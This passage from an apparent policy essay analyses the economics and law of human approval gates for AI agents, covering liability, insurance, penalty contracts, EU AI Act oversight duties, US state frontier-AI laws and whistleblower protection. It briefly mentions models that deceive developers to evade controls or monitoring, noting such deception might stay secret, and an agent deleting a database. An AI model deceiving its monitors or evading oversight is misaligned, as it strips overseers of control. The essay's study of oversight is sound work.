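Victims don't win every claim. If they win only a quarter of the time, the company expects to pay $250,000 a year and drops the gates. It keeps them only if victims win more than 30% of the time. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, describes two EU decisions that affect those odds. The EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

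Courts could instead make up for the failed claims with larger awards. If victims win a quarter of the time, an award of four times the harm brings the expected payment back to $1 million a year. But the company would need $400 million to pay the award.

### Companies that cannot pay

Steven Shavell analysed this obstacle in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). An actor with assets A that causes harm H can lose at most A, so it bears at most A/H of the harm. The table applies this limit to the company above, assuming that victims always win.

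| Company's assets | Most it can lose | Average yearly loss without gates | Keeps gates that cost $300,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $100 million | $1 million | Yes |
| $50 million | $50 million | $500,000 | Yes |
| $10 million | $10 million | $100,000 | No |

Suppose dropping the approval gates saves a company $300,000 but adds a 1% chance of a failure that leads to a $100 million damages award. Any company with less than $30 million drops the gates, because it can't lose more than it has. Doubling the award to $200 million doesn't change the decision of a company with $10 million, which would be bankrupt either way. A fine for dropping the gates can still influence that company, because the state can collect it before any failure happens. A $1 million fine with a 25% chance of detection adds $250,000 to the company's $100,000 of expected liability, and the $350,000 total exceeds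 the $300,000 saving.

Large companies can also make themselves judgment-proof, for instance by running their riskiest agents through a subsidiary that owns very little. Bauer cites work by Che and Spier on how companies arrange their finances to shield assets from claims. An AI agent held liable in its own right would be the extreme case, since it owns nothing. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual ways of controlling a human agent, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support liability.

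### Insurance, bonds and minimum assets

A law could require the company to insure itself for the full $100 million. The victims would then get their money, but the effect on the gates depends on what the insurer checks. Here is what dropping the gates would cost the company with $10 million:

| Arrangement | Average yearly cost of dropping the gates |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $100,000 |
| Full cover, and the insurer charges more if there are no gates | $1 million |
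| Full cover at the same price with or without gates | $0 |
| The same cover, but the company pays the first $5 million of any loss | $50,000 |

An insurer that monitors its customers charges them for the whole risk, including losses they couldn't pay themselves. The company therefore keeps its approval gates to avoid a $1 million increase in its premium. Insurance without monitoring is worse than no insurance. If the gates cost only $80,000, an uninsured company would keep them to protect its own $10 million, but a company with full cover at a fixed price would drop them because its money is no longer at risk.

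A deductible restores some of the incentive, but for gates that cost $300,000 it would have to be $30 million, more than the company owns. So the insurer has to inspect the gates. It can't tell from a log of approvals whether anybody read the requests, but it could plant dangerous requests and base the premium on how many the reviewers stop. The certification that ElevenLabs's voice agent passed is a broadly similar check, although a test before launch can't show whether a customer's reviewers are still reading requests a year later.

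A bond is money that the company deposits in advance and forfeits if its agents cause harm. A $30 million bond would be just enough to make the company keep the gates, but only if the money belonged to the owners. If they borrowed $20 million of it, the lender would take most of the loss in a bankruptcy and would have to do the monitoring. At 3% a year in lost returns, the bond would also cost $900,000 a year, three times as much as the gates.

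A minimum-asset rule is cheaper because the company can keep using its assets in the business, but those assets may be gone by the time anyone makes a claim. A $30 million minimum would also shut out small companies that would have kept their $80,000 approval gates without the rule.

### Promises to pay if human oversight fails

Clients can write their own penalties into a contract. In Bauer's model, firms sell expert work produced with AI, such as audits or legal advice, and say that their staff can catch the AI's mistakes. Clients can't tell whether this is true, but a firm can make the claim believable by promising to pay a sum, L, if the work fails and the client can prove it. The promise is believable because a firm whose staff catch nothing would have to pay more often.

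To compensate the client on average, the payment L that a firm promises if its work fails must be at least v/θ, where v is the value of the work and θ is the chance that the client can prove a failure. In one of Bauer's cases, a fixed-price software project, θ starts at 0.85. It falls if the firm checks the work with the same underlying AI model that produced it, because the checker will share some of the errors. If this lowers θ by 40%, to 0.51, a firm doing $100,000 of work has to promise about $196,000.

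L also has two upper limits. The first is the firm's solvency, which is the judgment-proof problem again, because a promise of $196,000 means little from a firm that could pay only $150,000. The second is legal, because courts refuse to enforce contractual penalties that they consider excessive, so L can't be more than some multiple, m, of v. The promise works only if both limits are above the lower bound.

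Bauer's main idea is that m depends on whether such promises already work. Since a 2015 decision of the UK Supreme Court, English courts have rejected a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer supposes that a court would accept real human oversight as such an interest, but only in a market where promises can actually secure it. What courts enforce then depends on what people expect them to enforce:

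m′ = 1 + λ·F(m)

Here m is the multiple that people expect, F(m) is the share of cases in which a promise of that size would work, λ is the extra multiple that courts allow when they recognise the interest, and m′ is the resulting average multiple. For England, Bauer sets λ at 3. If people expect courts to enforce twice the value of the work, promises work in 46% of cases and the average rises to 2.38. If they expect 1.5 times, promises work in only about 1% of cases and the average falls to 1.03. Expectations above the tipping point of 1.77 rise to 4, and those below it fall to 1, where courts enforce only ordinary compensation and no promise can prove that the oversight is real.

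Withdrawing insurance can push a market over this tipping point. Bauer applies the model to the generative AI exclusions that insurers introduced in January 2026. Suppose firms could pay five times a contract's value with insurance, but only 1.5 times without it. Most promises then stop working however generous the courts are, so judges see no interest to protect, and expectations fall and are below 1.77 after three periods. If insurance returns at that point, expectations keep falling towards 1 because the courts see too few working promises to be persuaded. If it returns after one period, expectations recover. A government backstop that keeps firms' ability to pay just above the tipping point during the withdrawal could therefore achieve more than generous cover that arrives too late.

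Bauer calibrated the model's values from court decisions and from assumptions in earlier papers of the same series, rather than estimating them. Other plausible values put the tipping point between about 1.6 and 2.2. The English multiple of 4 comes from a dispute over default interest on a loan. No court that Bauer knows of has ruled on whether human oversight counts as a legitimate interest, and one ruling that it does not would remove the effect in that country. In the United States, where courts test a penalty against the loss alone, the model has no tipping point and promises of this kind never work.

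Firms could also avoid the doctrine by writing the promise as a price adjustment instead of a penalty, so the lasting damage can't exceed the cost of redrafting the contract. A computer has checked the proof that expectations stay below the tipping point once they fall below it, which confirms the logic but not the assumptions about judges. Bauer runs a compliance firm, which could benefit if clients began to worry about oversight. Bauer also summarises another paper in the series, which models the insurer's choices as well. It finds that a client learns nothing from cover, however large, if the insurer doesn't monitor, because a firm with careless reviewers could make the same promise at the insurer's expense.

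### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, these systems must let overseers understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override the output and stop the system. A person doesn't generally have to approve each action, but two people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

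The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also retain the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant redesigns afterwards.

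Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, a law firm's copy of the penalty provisions, gives the maximum fine for breaching the duties in Article 26 as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies that supply high-risk systems face the same maximum for breaching their own obligations. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The July 2026 amendments extended this concession to "small mid-caps", companies just too large for the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business.

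The Act's oversight duties don't cover many of the gates discussed so far. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies recruitment agents as high-risk, but for coding agents it lists only the Act's transparency duties, plus a separate cybersecurity law if the code goes into certain products. On that reading, neither the deletion of Grigorev's database nor Amazon's December outage would have involved a breach of Article 14 or 26, even if it had happened after 2027.

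### New York, California and Illinois

The American state laws apply to the developers of the most powerful models and mainly require disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, in the version published by the New York State Senate, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, which has to cover the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

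A developer may still weaken its framework, but it has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law would therefore require a company to explain the kind of revision that Anthropic made voluntarily in February. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for a breach of the developer's own framework. Victims can't sue under the act. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the original limits were $10 million and $30 million, and the amendment brought the law closer to California's SB 53, which has the same revenue threshold.

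SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protection, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Those audits could show whether a company follows its framework, but the factory experiment in Gujarat suggests that much will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors.

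### How likely detection would have to be

A fine deters a breach only if the chance of paying it, multiplied by its size, is greater than the gain. For example, a company with annual revenue of 500 million, in euros or dollars, might save 2 million a year by not employing the people who should do its reviews. The American cases assume that the company promised those reviews in its framework and that its revenue is just above the threshold.

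| Law | Maximum fine | Share of revenue | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, oversight duties | €15 million | 3% | 13% |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | Even 100% is too low |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 67% |
| New York before the amendment, first violation | $10 million | 2% | 20% |

California's maximum fine of $1 million has the same problem as New York's first fine. The fines would deter more if prosecutors counted each missed review as a separate violation. In New York, three violations could cost $7 million, and the chance of being fined needed to deter a developer would fall to 29%. But for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is less than an hour's sales, and launching a model a week early could be worth far more.

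Even the EU figure of 13% is optimistic, because it assumes that the authority always imposes the maximum fine. If the typical fine were a fifth of the maximum, the company would have to expect detection 67% of the time. Under New York City's Local Law 144, a violation that drew a complaint had perhaps a 1.5% chance of detection. At that rate, the maximum EU fine has an expected cost of €225,000, about a ninth of what the company saves. The EU will also rely partly on complaints. Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the authority. But a rejected job applicant can't see whether a person read the software's recommendation, and a company may lawfully delete some of the evidence after six months.

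### Discounts for companies that report themselves

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that an authority can save effort, without weakening deterrence, by fining offenders less if they report themselves. Suppose the fine is €15 million and the chance of detection is 10%, so a company that stays silent expects to pay €1.5 million. If the authority charges €1.4 million to those that report themselves, every company that minimises its expected costs will do so. A breach still costs nearly as much as before, so almost the same companies are deterred. The authority must still look for companies that stay silent, but it no longer has to find the others, and it learns about the failures sooner.

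The discount for self-reporting has to be very large when detection is rare. If the discount were half the fine, a company would choose between a certain €7.5 million if it confessed and an expected €1.5 million if it stayed silent. It would confess only if it thought the chance of detection was above 50%, or if it greatly disliked risk. Waiving the fine altogether would go too far, because a company could then skip its reviews and report itself without paying anything.

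The EU Act requires authorities to consider whether a company reported its own breach, but it sets no fixed discount for doing so. New York requires developers to report incidents and penalises those that don't, but this may not be enough to make them report. If a developer breaks its own framework and an incident follows, reporting the incident exposes the breach and could bring a $1 million penalty. Staying silent adds a second violation, worth up to $3 million, but the developer pays the combined $4 million only if the state finds out. On these figures, the expected penalty is lower for staying silent if the chance of discovery is below 25%. An incident that kills someone would be hard to hide, but a model's deception of its monitors inside the company might stay secret. New York does keep incident reports out of public records, which reduces the reputational damage from reporting.

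### Whistleblowers

Employees can see things that logs don't record, such as a manager telling reviewers to approve everything before lunch. If 20 people know about a practice and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report rises to 33%. In the example above, that would raise the chance of detection from below the 13% needed for the EU fine to deter the company to well above it, if the authority acts on the reports.

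Protecting people who report matters because they bear most of the cost of reporting. An engineer who would give up $5,000 to see the practice stopped will keep quiet if reporting it carries a 20% chance of losing a job worth $100,000, an expected loss of $20,000. Cutting that chance to 4% reduces the expected loss to $4,000, so the engineer will report it.

California prohibits retaliation against whistleblowers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Its protection covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices that reviewers are approving requests without reading them may not be protected. The EU's general whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, but members of the public can report incidents.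 None of these rules gives reviewers much reason to report approvals they themselves gave without reading.

### When a fine becomes a price

The parents in Haifa treated a small fine as the price of being late, and a company could treat a $1 million cap the same way. The company knows the most it can lose, can budget for it, and may feel that paying settles the matter. Raising the cap helps, but a penalty that keeps growing until the company complies is harder to treat as a price.

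The European Union added a daily penalty in July 2026 for AI systems that its AI Office supervises, mainly those built by the developer of the underlying model and those that are part of very large online platforms. If a company ignores an order, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the company with €500 million in annual revenue, that is about €68,000 a day, compared with the roughly €5,500 a day it saves by leaving out the reviews. Because the penalty begins only after the Office has found a breach and issued an order, it does more to end breaches than to prevent them.

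### Compliance on paper

A legal duty to have human oversight can also produce rubber-stamping on a larger scale. Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns what overseers are able to do, but Bauer points out that an inspector can observe only procedures, such as whether the company assigned and trained someone. Bauer cites a trial in which 40 clinicians read knee scans with the help of AI. All of them could overrule the software, but automation bias still accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with it.

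New York's approach creates a different incentive: developers can be penalized for breaking their own frameworks, so they have a reason to promise less. A company that commits to having two people review every high-risk action takes a legal risk that it could avoid by committing to "appropriate oversight". The act limits this by listing subjects that every framework must describe in detail. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that publicly described its approvals as careful reviews, while knowing that nobody read the requests, could face a penalty for that description even if it had recorded every approval.

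### Liability that stops useful work

Penalties can also be too heavy. An AI service might create $3 million of value a year, of which its operator keeps $800,000 after paying for good approval gates. Failures that the gates miss might still cause $500,000 of harm a year. If the operator pays for all of that harm, it still earns $300,000. If courts award twice the harm, it loses $200,000 a year and shuts the service down, and society loses a net benefit of $2.5 million a year. If the operator kept only $400,000 of the value, even ordinary compensation would close the service, because the operator would pay for all the harm but receive little of the benefit.

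Legislators have tried to limit this burden by exempting smaller companies or capping their fines. Under the EU Act, a small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover faces a fine of at most €3 million instead of €15 million. If it could save €2 million by skipping its reviews, the probability of detection needed to deter it would rise from 13% to 67%. But small companies are the most likely to be judgment-proof, so these concessions weaken fines where liability is already weak. Compulsory insurance could compensate for this if insurers monitored the companies they cover, but some providers of useful services couldn't afford the premiums.

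Another way to avoid driving out useful services is to hold a company liable only if it failed to review properly. The company in the example would then keep its whole $800,000 as long as its gates worked, and would still have a strong reason to maintain them. Its victims would bear the $500,000 of harm that careful review can't prevent. A court would also have to decide, perhaps years later, whether somebody had read the request or had only clicked "approve".
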